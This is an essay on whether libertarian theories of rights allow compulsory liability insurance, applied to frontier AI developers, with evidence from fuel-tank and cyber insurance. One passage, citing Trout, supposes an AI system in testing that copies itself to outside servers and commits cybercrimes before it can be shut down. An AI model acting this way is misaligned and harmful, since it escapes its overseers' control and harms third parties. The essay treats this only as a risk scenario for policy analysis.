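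Nozick accepts that this arrangement does not fully compensate people who are killed. The money a victim received in life is far less than the measured harm, and people who are never harmed receive just as much. He thinks each person might still consider the arrangement reasonably satisfactory in advance. He also notes that it would give people a reason to raise the official monetary value of their lives, so they could sell their claims for more.

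This solution depends on the injurer's ability to pay, because a company buying claims will pay only for what it expects to collect. If the injurer could pay one cent on the dollar, the $10 million claim would bring in $100,000, and nobody would offer more than $10 for it today. The person at risk would then lose nearly all the value of his claim because of the injurer's poverty, and he would lose it at once, whether or not an accident ever happened. If payment of the full claim were secured, the price would rise back towards $1,000, but nobody would buy a claim payable only if humanity went extinct.

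### The question on page 78

Nozick then drops the assumption that everyone can pay. He writes that some people will have neither the money to compensate those they harm nor insurance, and he asks whether others may stop them from acting.

Nozick distinguishes between two rules. The first forbids an act unless the actor compensates the people he harms, so a penniless driver who never hits anyone complies with it. The second forbids the act to anyone who could not pay compensation, so the same driver may be punished although he has hurt nobody. Nozick sees that this second rule, a cover requirement, needs its own justification. He asks whether a person violates someone's rights merely by acting "without sufficient means or liability insurance to cover its risks".

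One consideration is freedom. A great many actions make life slightly more dangerous for others, and Nozick thinks that prohibiting all of them for people who could not pay for the harm would fit poorly with the idea of a free society, where people may act as they like so long as they do not harm others in specified ways. Under such a ban, a tenant with no savings would need proof of insurance to cook dinner on a gas stove, because he could burn down a building worth millions, while his landlord could cook without it because he could pay from his own assets. The ban would also stop many people whose actions would never have harmed anyone.

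Nozick asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" If an uninsured driver who cannot pay compensation cripples a pedestrian, the pedestrian bears a large part of the cost of the driver's freedom to drive. Nozick rejects the argument that the state may sacrifice one person for the greater good of others, so he can hardly accept a driver's argument that cars do more good than harm overall.

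Nozick does not say which side is right. He instead proposes a principle of compensation, under which those who prohibit acts that only might have done harm must make up for the disadvantages they impose on the people they stop. A government could use this principle to work out what it would owe for a justified prohibition, but not to decide whether lack of cover is enough to justify one, or how large a risk must be before cover matters. Nozick says he is not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he has not worked out.

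Thirty pages later, Nozick seems to treat insurance as an ordinary expense of driving that drivers should expect to pay themselves. To work out what society owes an epileptic whom it forbids to drive, he subtracts what driving would have cost the epileptic anyway, including insurance, petrol and repairs. If taxis cost $9,000 a year and running a car would have cost $6,000, society owes the $3,000 difference. But he is only doing a calculation here, and does not argue that insurance should be compulsory.

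### How strong are the rights?

The answer depends largely on what kind of right the potential victim has, and commentators disagree about which kind Nozick had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, chapter 4 treats a right as only a claim to due compensation, unless compensation would be impossible or severely difficult. In such cases, nobody may cross the right-holder's boundary without consent. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* add that, on this reading, the state may suppress even plainly dangerous conduct only in such cases.

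Inability to pay is then extremely important. A rich person may impose some risks that a poor person may not, because only the rich person can pay the required compensation. The obstacles to compensation that the encyclopedia discusses are mainly ones like death and fear, which don't depend on the injurer's wealth. But on page 71 Nozick lists payments beyond the agent's means alongside injuries that money cannot repair, so inability to pay could easily be treated as another such obstacle. The remaining difficulty is that this reading concerns people who actually cross a boundary, while an uninsured driver only might cross one.

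Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, attributes a stronger kind of right to Nozick. On this account, rights are nearly absolute and protect people's choices, so striking someone without his valid consent wrongs him even if it leaves him better off. Compensation afterwards cannot replace consent. A developer worth $1 trillion would therefore have no more right to endanger strangers than a start-up with no assets, and compulsory insurance would not change that.

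Nozick's text supports both readings. He writes that nobody may use people for other ends without their consent, and his later chapter on property also makes the owner's choice central. According to the encyclopedia, chapter 4 is hard to reconcile with these passages. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, goes further and argues that Nozick tacitly gave up absolute rights for restricted ones, and that this is central to why his defence of the state fails. Warren's criticism may be fair for the book as a whole, but for accidental harm the restricted rights look more workable. If rights were absolute and covered even small risks, nobody could drive to work without the consent of everyone along the road.

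### The manufacturer, the epileptic driver and the AI developer

Nozick uses two examples to show who deserves compensation for being stopped from taking a risk. In one, a manufacturer wants to use an efficient but very risky process that will do no harm if things go well. Nozick asks whether the people who live near the factory must compensate him for the profit he loses if they stop him, and answers "Surely not."

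Nozick's other example is an epileptic driver, who might drive all his life without an accident. Nobody can tell in advance whether he will have one, and Nozick asks why he should carry the full burden of other people's inability to predict. Almost everyone drives, and in a society built around the car, being forbidden to drive is a serious handicap. Nozick therefore argues that those who forbid him to drive for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis.

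Nozick first tries to distinguish the driver from the manufacturer by asking whether the activity is a normal part of most people's lives, but he sees that the answer depends on how one describes the activity. The manufacturer is using an unusual process, but he is also earning a living, which is as normal as driving. So Nozick looks instead at the position in which the prohibition leaves each person. It leaves the driver worse off than people normally are, but not the manufacturer, who loses his most profitable option and keeps other profitable ones. If the dangerous process were somehow the manufacturer's only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks he too should perhaps receive compensation.

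Nozick never applied these examples to AI, but a company that trains the most capable systems looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic driver. Few people or firms do this work. Alphabet and Amazon have other large businesses, and engineers at a start-up that only trains such systems could find well-paid work writing other software. The investors would lose money, perhaps a lot, but Nozick's manufacturer gets no compensation for losing his best investment. The epileptic driver is a better model for some of the people who use AI. A blind man who relies on an AI system to read his post and do his job would be at a real disadvantage if a safety rule took it away.

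AI developers also differ from drivers in that most people at risk from an advanced AI system impose no comparable risk on the company that built it. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, objects that Nozick looks at each risky act in isolation, as something one person does to another, when in ordinary life everyone both creates risks and bears them. Nozick discusses a proposal of this kind by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. Rabinowitz's objection is a good one for driving, but it has much less force for AI developers because the risk is not mutual. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) relies on the same imbalance to argue that developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes.

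Rabinowitz's second point, which does apply to AI, is that risky acts call for public rules, judged by their results, and that special principles, perhaps democratic ones, should settle who has the authority to make them. A cover requirement needs such a rule, since someone has to decide whether a developer must show $1 million or $20 billion in cover. Nozick concedes a version of this difficulty when he says that without a central authority nobody is entitled to decide which risky activities are valuable enough to permit.

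The comparison with the manufacturer holds only if AI development is dangerous enough to justify stopping it, and Nozick gives no figure for how dangerous that is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, offers some evidence. The estimated probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 5 per cent for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. For most of the risks, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI primarily accountable, together with governments and other regulators. These are judgments about AI as a whole, so they cannot show that any one company's next system is as dangerous as the manufacturer's process.

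The manufacturer's ability to pay also makes no difference in Nozick's example. The neighbours may stop him because the process is too dangerous, and being rich would not give him a better claim to compensation for being stopped. The example therefore supports stopping a sufficiently dangerous developer whatever its assets, but it does not settle whether a developer whose work is less dangerous must be able to pay before it starts.

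## Do other libertarian theories allow compulsory cover?

Nozick left open whether others may stop a person merely because he could not pay for the harm he might do. Murray Rothbard, an economist who thought that even a minimal state violates people's rights, was firmer, and his principles seem to rule out any cover requirement. Libertarians who want one must explain what an uninsured person has done wrong if he has hurt nobody.

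### Force only against an invasion

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard argues that the law should forbid only physical invasions of another person's body or justly owned property. Someone who sells a better razor blade may ruin a rival, but he hasn't invaded the rival's body or property. Rothbard would allow force against a person only once that person commits an overt act, such as pointing a gun at somebody, and he doesn't count vague threats or owning a weapon as overt acts.

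Rothbard favours strict liability for people who cause harm, so a shopkeeper who shoots a policeman after mistaking him for a rioter must pay, however reasonable the mistake. The firm with $40 million in Shavell's model would owe its victims the full $100 million after an accident. But until the accident it has invaded nobody, even though it could not pay that sum.

Rothbard comes closest to discussing compulsory cover when he writes about building codes. He thinks a builder whose building collapses should pay for the damage. But he considers it illegitimate for a legislature to impose codes and inspections on every builder, because this uses force against people whose buildings have not collapsed. Compulsory cover also penalises uninsured firms that have had no accident.

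Rothbard accepts that this leaves people exposed to danger, but replies that everyone must bear the risks to his own person and property. People may share those risks by buying insurance, or pay someone else to take them on, as with a bond, but no group may force another to take over its risks. This reply doesn't fit the neighbours of an explosives store well, because the owner created the risk they want covered.

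He has a better argument in a chapter against Nozick, reprinted by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He argues that once fear of risky behaviour justifies force, there is no obvious place to stop. For example, because drunk people commit more crimes, the state could ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. In a passage on self-defence, also published by Mises Daily, he adds that if people who skipped their vitamins became irritable and more prone to crime, the state could force everyone to take vitamins.

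These examples are stronger objections to bans than to cover requirements. A firm that must insure can continue its work, and if the insurer prices the risk well, a fairly safe firm pays little. But Rothbard also denies that anyone can measure most risks, except in cases like roulette, where the same random event repeats. Motor insurers price risks that are much less regular than that, so he surely overstates the difficulty. His case is stronger for a new kind of AI system, because a developer could fairly complain if the state made it buy cover at a price that was little more than a guess.

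### Can a grave risk be imminent?

Rothbard would let someone threatened with a gun shoot first, even though the gunman may be bluffing. He therefore permits force against uncertain harm, and a supporter of compulsory cover might ask why a small chance of an enormous disaster should not justify force too.

Rothbard takes his test from the legal theorist Randy Barnett. The act must tend directly and substantially to bring about the crime, so risk alone is not enough. Rothbard notes that Barnett first required an intention to commit a crime but later withdrew that condition. Rothbard also thinks an innocent bystander may defend himself against someone whose stray shot would hit him. An accident in progress could therefore justify force.

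The size of the possible harm does not make it imminent, though. A developer whose system might help someone make a virus two years from now is more like the owner of a weapon than the man pointing one. If a system had begun to shut down a hospital's ventilators, its victims could act at once. Rothbard would also resolve any doubt in the developer's favour, because he wants proof beyond reasonable doubt even in civil cases. He would not accept higher rates of lung cancer among smokers as proof that smoking caused the disease.

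Insurance makes no difference in either case. An uninsured developer may keep running a system that is merely dangerous, but a developer with $20 billion of cover must still stop a system that is attacking a hospital.

Private owners could still require insurance. Rothbard expects the owner of a private road to set pollution rules for the cars on it, because people living nearby could sue him over the fumes. A company that rents out computing power could likewise turn away uninsured developers without violating anyone's rights. But the company would have little reason to do so unless victims could sue it as well, and a developer with its own data centres would not need the company's permission.

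### A numerical limit on risk

Sauer's *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) appeared in the same issue of the Cato Journal as Rothbard's article but offers a very different analysis. Sauer thinks existing libertarian principles cannot settle disputes about risk. He imagines trucks carrying drums marked "toxic" into the woods of a farm above a region's drinking water. The farm's new owner has posted guard dogs and refuses to say what he is doing. Nothing has leaked, and the drums may contain nothing toxic, but Sauer would let the neighbours demand evidence that the drums are safe.

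Sauer considers a system much like Rothbard's, with strict liability after an accident and no remedy before it. One fault he finds is that the injurer may be insolvent. Making him carry adequate insurance would not save the system, Sauer argues, because for many people no sum of money makes up for death or serious injury. He would therefore let courts stop an activity according to the danger it poses to each person:

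- If the chance of serious harm is about 1 in 100,000 a year or more, a court may stop the activity.
- If it is about 1 in a million, the two sides should compromise.
- If it is 1 in 10 million or less, the person at risk has no remedy.

Sauer derives these figures from lifetime risks. He thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious injury is too much to impose on anyone, and a 1-in-100,000 chance is too small to complain about. The middle of that range is about 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, or roughly one in a million per year. These numbers don't follow from libertarian theory, but they let Sauer permit everyday activities such as barbecues.

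One of his borderline cases is a company that keeps explosives in a shed near another firm's office. If a reinforced concrete box costing a few hundred dollars would greatly reduce the danger, he suggests that the company install one and its neighbour share the cost. When a borderline risk is expensive to reduce, whoever creates it might pay the people exposed a small sum in advance and still be liable for any accident.

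A firm may therefore operate without insurance if its work is safe enough, but it must stop if its work is too dangerous, however much cover it has. Sauer gives insurance the smaller role of evidence. A company could show the court a good rating from an insurer with a record of sound judgment. The rating would be worth little if the insurer had as little at stake as West Fertilizer's insurer did.

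James Johnston, an oil company economist whose comment appeared with Sauer's article, objected that Sauer's standard leaves out the size of the damage. This is a serious fault when the standard is applied to AI. A system with a 1-in-10-million chance each year of killing everyone would impose only a trivial risk on each person by that standard, but it would cause an expected 800 deaths a year.

### Risk as a cost imposed now

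Lester argues in *Libertarian Rectification* that the uninsured person has already done something to others by putting them at risk. He defines a tort as an imposed cost for which the victim is due restitution, and he counts risk as such a cost even if no accident follows. The cost is roughly what the person at risk would have asked for in advance to accept the risk. To rule out inflated claims, a court would consider what a reasonable person would have asked for.

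Lester's measure can also show why the injurer's wealth matters. Suppose the firm with $40 million exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 5 per cent chance of an explosion that would cost each of them $100,000. If they expected full damages, they would have little to fear financially. But the firm could pay them only $40,000 each. Each neighbour therefore has a 5 per cent chance of losing $60,000, and would want at least $3,000 to accept that risk.

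The firm would owe its neighbours $3 million now and could expect to pay another $2 million in damages. The total equals the $5 million premium for full cover, so on Lester's theory the firm could either pay its neighbours or insure, at about the same cost. If it did neither, it would already owe them money, whether or not the explosion ever happened. This is a better libertarian reason for a cover requirement than any Nozick gives, because the requirement would secure a debt that already exists.

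Lester would sometimes go further and stop a dangerous person before he harms anyone. If a criminal is so likely to offend again that the danger to the public outweighs the harm prison would do him, the public could bring a class action to restrain him. Lester compares this to banning home-made nuclear devices. He is much less worried about people who threaten only fairly cheap property and will pay for it in full, since their victims lose nothing. It might follow that others may stop a firm when its insurance lapses, even if they should leave it alone while it is insured.

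Lester's suggestions for making debtors pay after the harm are less useful here. He says an injurer could work off the debt, and at the extreme he mentions selling the injurer's organs or making him fight as a gladiator on pay television. But someone who handed over $50,000 a year for forty years would pay only $2 million, and a bankrupt company cannot work off a debt.

Payment in advance has practical problems too. Lester admits in a note that it may often be too hard to detect a risk or find the people who bear it. If a life is worth $10 million, a developer who imposed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would owe each person alive $10, or $80 billion in total. A court would first need some way to establish the odds.

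Compulsory cover would be easier to defend if people had a right to the security itself. Simons suggests such a right in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, though he is writing about the duty to repair wrongs, not arguing as a libertarian. He includes a bond or insurance among the things potential victims might claim in advance. In some cases, which he calls "conditional fault", a person may carry on a harmful activity only if he first gives assurance that he can pay. A libertarian who adopted this idea would still need to explain where the right comes from, and Lester's account of imposed costs offers one answer.

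### No-fault motor insurance

Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, tries to justify an insurance scheme from Nozick's own premises. Under no-fault insurance, drivers give up the right to sue one another for negligence and insure themselves against the losses that other drivers cause them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people may forbid a merely risky act if they make up for the disadvantage.
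2. Enforcing one's own claims against wrongdoers is such an act, so the state may forbid it and offer its courts instead.
3. The compensation follows an objective standard. Someone who loves hunting down wrongdoers gets nothing extra for the lost thrill.
4. The right to sue a careless driver is valuable mainly for the money it brings.
5. Under a no-fault scheme, an injured driver usually gets less than he would from a successful lawsuit, but he is almost certain to get something. The scheme may also save a good deal on lawyers and courts.
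6. If the average driver does at least as well as he would under the courts, the scheme makes up for the lost right to sue.

Handfield leaves it to others to determine whether the savings are large enough. He also considers the complaint that careless drivers would escape punishment. He replies, borrowing from the philosopher Jules Coleman, that careless drivers who happen to hit nobody are as much at fault as those who hit someone, and that the scheme could charge all careless drivers higher contributions.

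Even if every step is sound, the argument only justifies forbidding lawsuits. Handfield concedes that Nozick would not let the state compel people to join the scheme and pay for it. A driver could accept compensation for losing his right to sue and still refuse to join, so an uninsured driver who has hurt nobody may keep driving. Handfield expects almost everyone to join anyway, because an outsider accused of causing an injury would face a powerful insurer alone.

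The claim that the average driver does well enough depends on driving being common and mutual. Each driver gives up the right to sue others but gains protection from being sued. Someone who doesn't develop AI would lose the right to sue developers and gain no useful protection in return. The promise of near-certain payment depends on accidents being numerous and mostly small, so that contributions can cover them. Nearly universal membership is also plausible only because nearly everyone drives. The objective standard of compensation and the state's power to forbid private enforcement do not depend on these features of driving.

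A no-fault scheme for AI could also weaken developers' incentive to take care. A developer with $40 million could lose all of it if its victims can sue. If victims had to insure themselves and could not sue, the developer would pay no damages, so it would have less reason to take care unless the scheme charged it according to the danger it created.

### Insurance for factory workers

*A Nozickian Case for Compulsory Employment Injury Insurance* (Bäumlisberger, 2020) defends compulsion more directly. It is about sweatshops, where workers do dangerous jobs for very low pay. In the worst recent case, the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500.

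He begins with what employers owe their workers. A labour contract cannot specify every task, so workers agree to follow instructions and the employer decides how they work. The employer is therefore responsible for injuries that result from those decisions. The employer also keeps whatever profit good luck brings, so he should pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. Since money cannot restore a disabled worker's power to pursue his own plans, the employer must guard against permanent injury as well as pay for it.

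Bäumlisberger then imagines decent employers and workers without a state, much as Nozick does to justify the minimal state. Their contracts are vague about accidents, so even well-meaning people quarrel over who should pay. Workers first collect money for injured colleagues. They are too poor to insure alone, so they form mutual insurance funds, and the market gradually becomes concentrated. Eventually, employers and workers accept a compulsory system with common safety standards because it costs them less than constant conflict.

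The argument is weakest where it moves to compulsion, because an employer who would rather stay out has not agreed to anything, even if most reasonable employers would have. Handfield stops short of compulsion for much the same reason. The argument also relies on people who deal with each other every day and often see accidents. An AI developer has no contract with most of the people it endangers, and those people will not form a mutual fund in response to a catastrophe that has never happened. The duty to prevent permanent injury applies better to AI developers, because Bäumlisberger bases it on a duty of non-interference that libertarians think everyone owes to strangers too.

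### Is limited liability a contract or a privilege?

Most AI developers are companies, so it also matters whether their owners are entitled to limited liability. Lenders who know the terms and could refuse to lend have agreed not to pursue shareholders, but the neighbours of a fertilizer plant have made no such agreement. Rothbard made this distinction in *Power and Market* (1970), where he considered limited liability a matter of free contract towards lenders but an illegitimate privilege towards tort victims. He added that tort claims were a small part of any corporation's liabilities, but this would not be true of a company whose accident cost more than it owned.

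Kinsella sees no privilege, because in his view shareholders owe the victims nothing in the first place.

Rothbard's 1982 article gives Kinsella some support. Rothbard argues that only people who commit a tort, or direct others to commit it, should pay. He says that a corporation "does not act" and that an employer should not have to pay for what an employee does without the employer's direction. He specifically rejects the argument that whoever takes the gains from a worker's activity should bear the losses. Bäumlisberger gives a similar reason for making factory owners pay for bad luck.

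Taken literally, Rothbard's rule would protect the company from liability as well as its shareholders. Executives would be liable only for harm they had directed. If an engineer made a catastrophic mistake that nobody had ordered, the victims could claim only against the engineer, so in almost every large accident the person liable would be unable to pay for the harm.

If limited liability towards strangers is a privilege, the state could grant it only to companies with adequate cover. Owners who did not want to insure could still run the business, but they would be personally liable for harm it caused to strangers. This is probably the easiest cover requirement for a libertarian to accept, because it stops nobody from acting and requires no theory of risk. Rothbard would presumably have preferred to abolish the privilege outright. Anyone who agrees with Kinsella would object that the condition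 makes shareholders of companies without adequate cover liable for debts they do not owe.

### May others stop an uncovered act before it does harm?

The answers below apply each theory to someone who has not yet hurt anyone but could not pay for the harm he might do. The answer for Lester partly extends what he says about dangerous criminals.

| Author | May others stop him? | Would cover change the answer? |
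|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | Only if an invasion has begun or is imminent | No |
| Sauer | Yes, if the yearly risk of serious harm to a person is about 1 in 100,000 or more | Only as evidence that the risk is lower |
| Lester | Yes, if the danger costs others more than stopping would cost him | Yes, because people who expect full payment bear a smaller cost |
| Handfield | No, though the state may replace lawsuits with a voluntary insurance scheme | No |
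| Bäumlisberger | Yes, if he is an employer who refuses to join the compulsory scheme | Yes, if he also meets its safety standards |

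## Would compulsory insurance make AI developers safer?

Compulsory insurance would give the victims of an AI accident somebody to collect from. Most of its supporters hope it would also prevent some accidents, because an insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to make its customers careful. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because developers have less reason to be careful when an insurer will pay for the harm they cause.

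Liability insurance also depends on developers being legally liable for the harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on California's draft, warns that insurance alone probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. If the courts would not make a developer pay for a blackout, its liability insurer would not pay either, and would have no reason to prevent one.

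### How an insurer changes what its customers do

An insurer can charge riskier customers more. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged American petrol stations $185 a year to cover a new double-walled underground fuel tank, and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Yin, Kunreuther and White calculate in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in discounted premiums over thirty years, and cost at most about $3,000 extra to buy. A leak also raised a station's later premiums by 10 to 20 per cent.

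A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of each loss. Inspections and monitoring let the insurer check how careful the customer is, and can also change the customer's behaviour. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30 per cent safer still.

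An insurer can also attach conditions to its cover or refuse to sell it. In 1997, one insurer in Yin's comparison refused to cover stations with bare steel tanks from 1975 that had no protection against rust. Some insurers also pay for research. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

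An AI insurer could do much the same. It might pay experts to attack a system before its release, require defences against malicious instructions hidden in the web pages the system reads, and charge more as the developer gains users.

Compulsory insurance doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Trout also cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard, even though careless drivers risk their own lives. A developer insured against harm to strangers has less to fear from an accident than a driver does.

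A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by hiding evidence of its customer's carelessness so that a court is less likely to order payment. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail. He thinks strict liability makes it less likely, because victims don't have to prove carelessness and so lose less when the evidence disappears.

### When insurance does more good than harm

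Trout offers a framework for predicting which effect will be larger. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. That depends partly on how careless the firm would be without insurance, because an insurer could only make matters worse if the firm already took ideal care.

He expects firms to be most careless about rare accidents that cost strangers more than $100 million, because customers and experience do little to correct that carelessness. In one of his examples, a system still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down.

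Competition and overconfidence explain part of this carelessness, and Trout adds two other causes. First, safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying. Second, a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of the others, as the Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged the nuclear industry's, so each developer would like the rest to pay for preventing one. An insurer that covered every leading developer could help correct both problems, because it would save money from a safety discovery whichever developer used it.

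The other half of the framework concerns how hard the insurer tries to reduce risk. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. An insurer that one accident could ruin also can't safely sell cheap cover and wait for data on losses, as insurers often do in a new market. Specialists tend to do better than general insurers, and most of the success stories involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. A single insurer may also do more than several competing ones, because if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can win that customer with a lower premium.

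Having a single insurer for the whole industry could backfire under a negligence rule, though, because courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. The insurer would want laggards to catch up with normal practice but have little interest in research that raised the standard, since that could make all its other customers look careless. This is another reason for Trout to prefer strict liability.

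Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from a framework in which specialist insurers perform best. The company did not fund this research, but its interest in the result makes evidence from other industries more important.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

The best evidence comes from insurance rules for fuel tanks. Many American petrol stations are small businesses, and a bad leak can cost more to clean up than the station is worth. In 1988 federal regulators therefore required tank owners to prove they could pay, by buying at least $1 million of cover per leak or joining a state fund with similar protection.

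Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a petrol tax paid for most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Yin and colleagues used the other two states to estimate what would have happened in Michigan without the change. Their data covered about 236,000 tanks.

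| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, private insurance from 1995 | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois, state fund throughout | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana, state fund throughout | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became less common everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But the number of leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues conclude that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks in eight years, which would have cost roughly $400 million to clean up.

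That estimate may be too high, because Michigan began with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 sites, and private insurance would account for only the further drop to 2.56. That is about 2,000 leaks avoided, which is still a large effect.

Site closures don't explain the difference well, because Michigan's sites did not close at a higher rate than those in Illinois. Concealment is also a weak explanation. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

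The study compares two kinds of insurance, though, so it doesn't directly show whether insurance is better than none. A state fund that charges everyone the same resembles the insurer in Shavell's model that cannot observe care. Michigan's experience therefore supports Shavell's conclusion that compulsory cover works much better when the price depends on the risk. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) addressed the comparison with no insurance in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They found that insurance could produce the right amount of care where fines after a leak did not, because small firms escaped the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

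Drawing lessons for AI is harder. Trout lists tank leaks among the catastrophic risks that insurance has reduced, but the average leak cost $125,000 to clean up, far below his $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. Americans also still discover about 6,300 new leaks a year. The tanks show that insurance can reduce frequent accidents with well-understood causes. An insurer could judge a tank's risk mostly from its age and material, but no equally simple facts reveal whether an AI system is dangerous.

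### The dispute over cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and other computer failures is a closer comparison. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it did little to make companies more secure.

Cyber insurers began with poor data because the law required companies to report few attacks other than breaches of personal data. Their data also went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose so fast that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

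Insurers also found it hard to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and companies that improved their security often did not get a lower price. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to rivals that asked fewer questions.

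Insurers also did not know which precautions worked best. Their claims files often did not show what protection a customer had in place, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged anyone from recording it, in case a victim used the record in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. If a criminal uses an AI system to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the insurer may ever find out. They make an exception for accidents like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. For other harms, they think governments should first require companies to report incidents, and only then rely on insurers to prevent them.

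Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making this precaution standard. Trout adds that insurers can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear reactor, so they need not wait for accidents to get data.

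He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017 a destructive attack called NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums that year. This is good evidence that insurers can charge enough to cover claims overall. It doesn't show that companies suffered fewer attacks, because an insurer can profit from careless customers by charging them enough. CSIS sides with the sceptics, saying that the market took about twenty years to mature and never developed ways to check customers' precautions well enough to discipline them.

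Trout's better reply is that even crude premiums can reduce risk by discouraging activity. An insurer that cannot tell how careful a developer is can still charge more as the developer gains users. Shavell's model gives the same result when the insurer cannot observe care. For this to work, the average premium must be roughly right. Cyber insurers have thousands of past claims to help them set premiums, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have none.

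### Two kinds of mandate

Trout compares a law that he thinks would achieve little with one that he thinks could work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Against what | Many harms, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
| Exclusions | Many | None for the named catastrophes, even attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
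| Cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong outside insurers |

He expects several insurers to compete to sell the shallow cover. Most would inspect little and wait to see what claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, even though he thinks those are the harms developers most need an incentive to prevent.

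A broad mandate might also be expensive for the public, especially if it came with broad strict liability. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* notes that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. Businesses would raise prices to cover the cost of insuring the same injuries again, so the people the law protects could end up worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. This objection is weaker against a mandate limited to catastrophes, which few people's own policies would fully cover.

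The largest companies would get round the broad mandate with pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Google and Microsoft already have them. Victims might still collect, because these companies are rich, but nobody outside the company would check its work. Trout would therefore bar companies from using captives to meet the requirement.

This part of Trout's proposal goes beyond the problem of injurers who cannot pay. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars can compensate the victims of a $2 billion accident without insurance. Trout wants it to insure anyway because he thinks competition and overconfidence make rich developers careless too. A libertarian who cares only that victims are compensated would have no reason to support this requirement.

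Trout would prefer the insurer to be a mutual owned by the leading developers. It would return any surplus to its members, who could lend it engineers to help judge risks that outsiders struggle to understand. If the developers failed to set one up, the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk no insurer wants to take alone. Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents than the mutual, but he thinks developers would be more willing to cooperate if they knew it was the alternative.

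Each member of the mutual would want the others to be careful, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the members are also racing one another to develop AI, and all of them would save time and money if the mutual's conditions were lenient. They might also object to letting a competitor's engineers inspect their most valuable systems. Trout relies on no single member controlling the board, which helps if one member wants lenient conditions but not if they all do.

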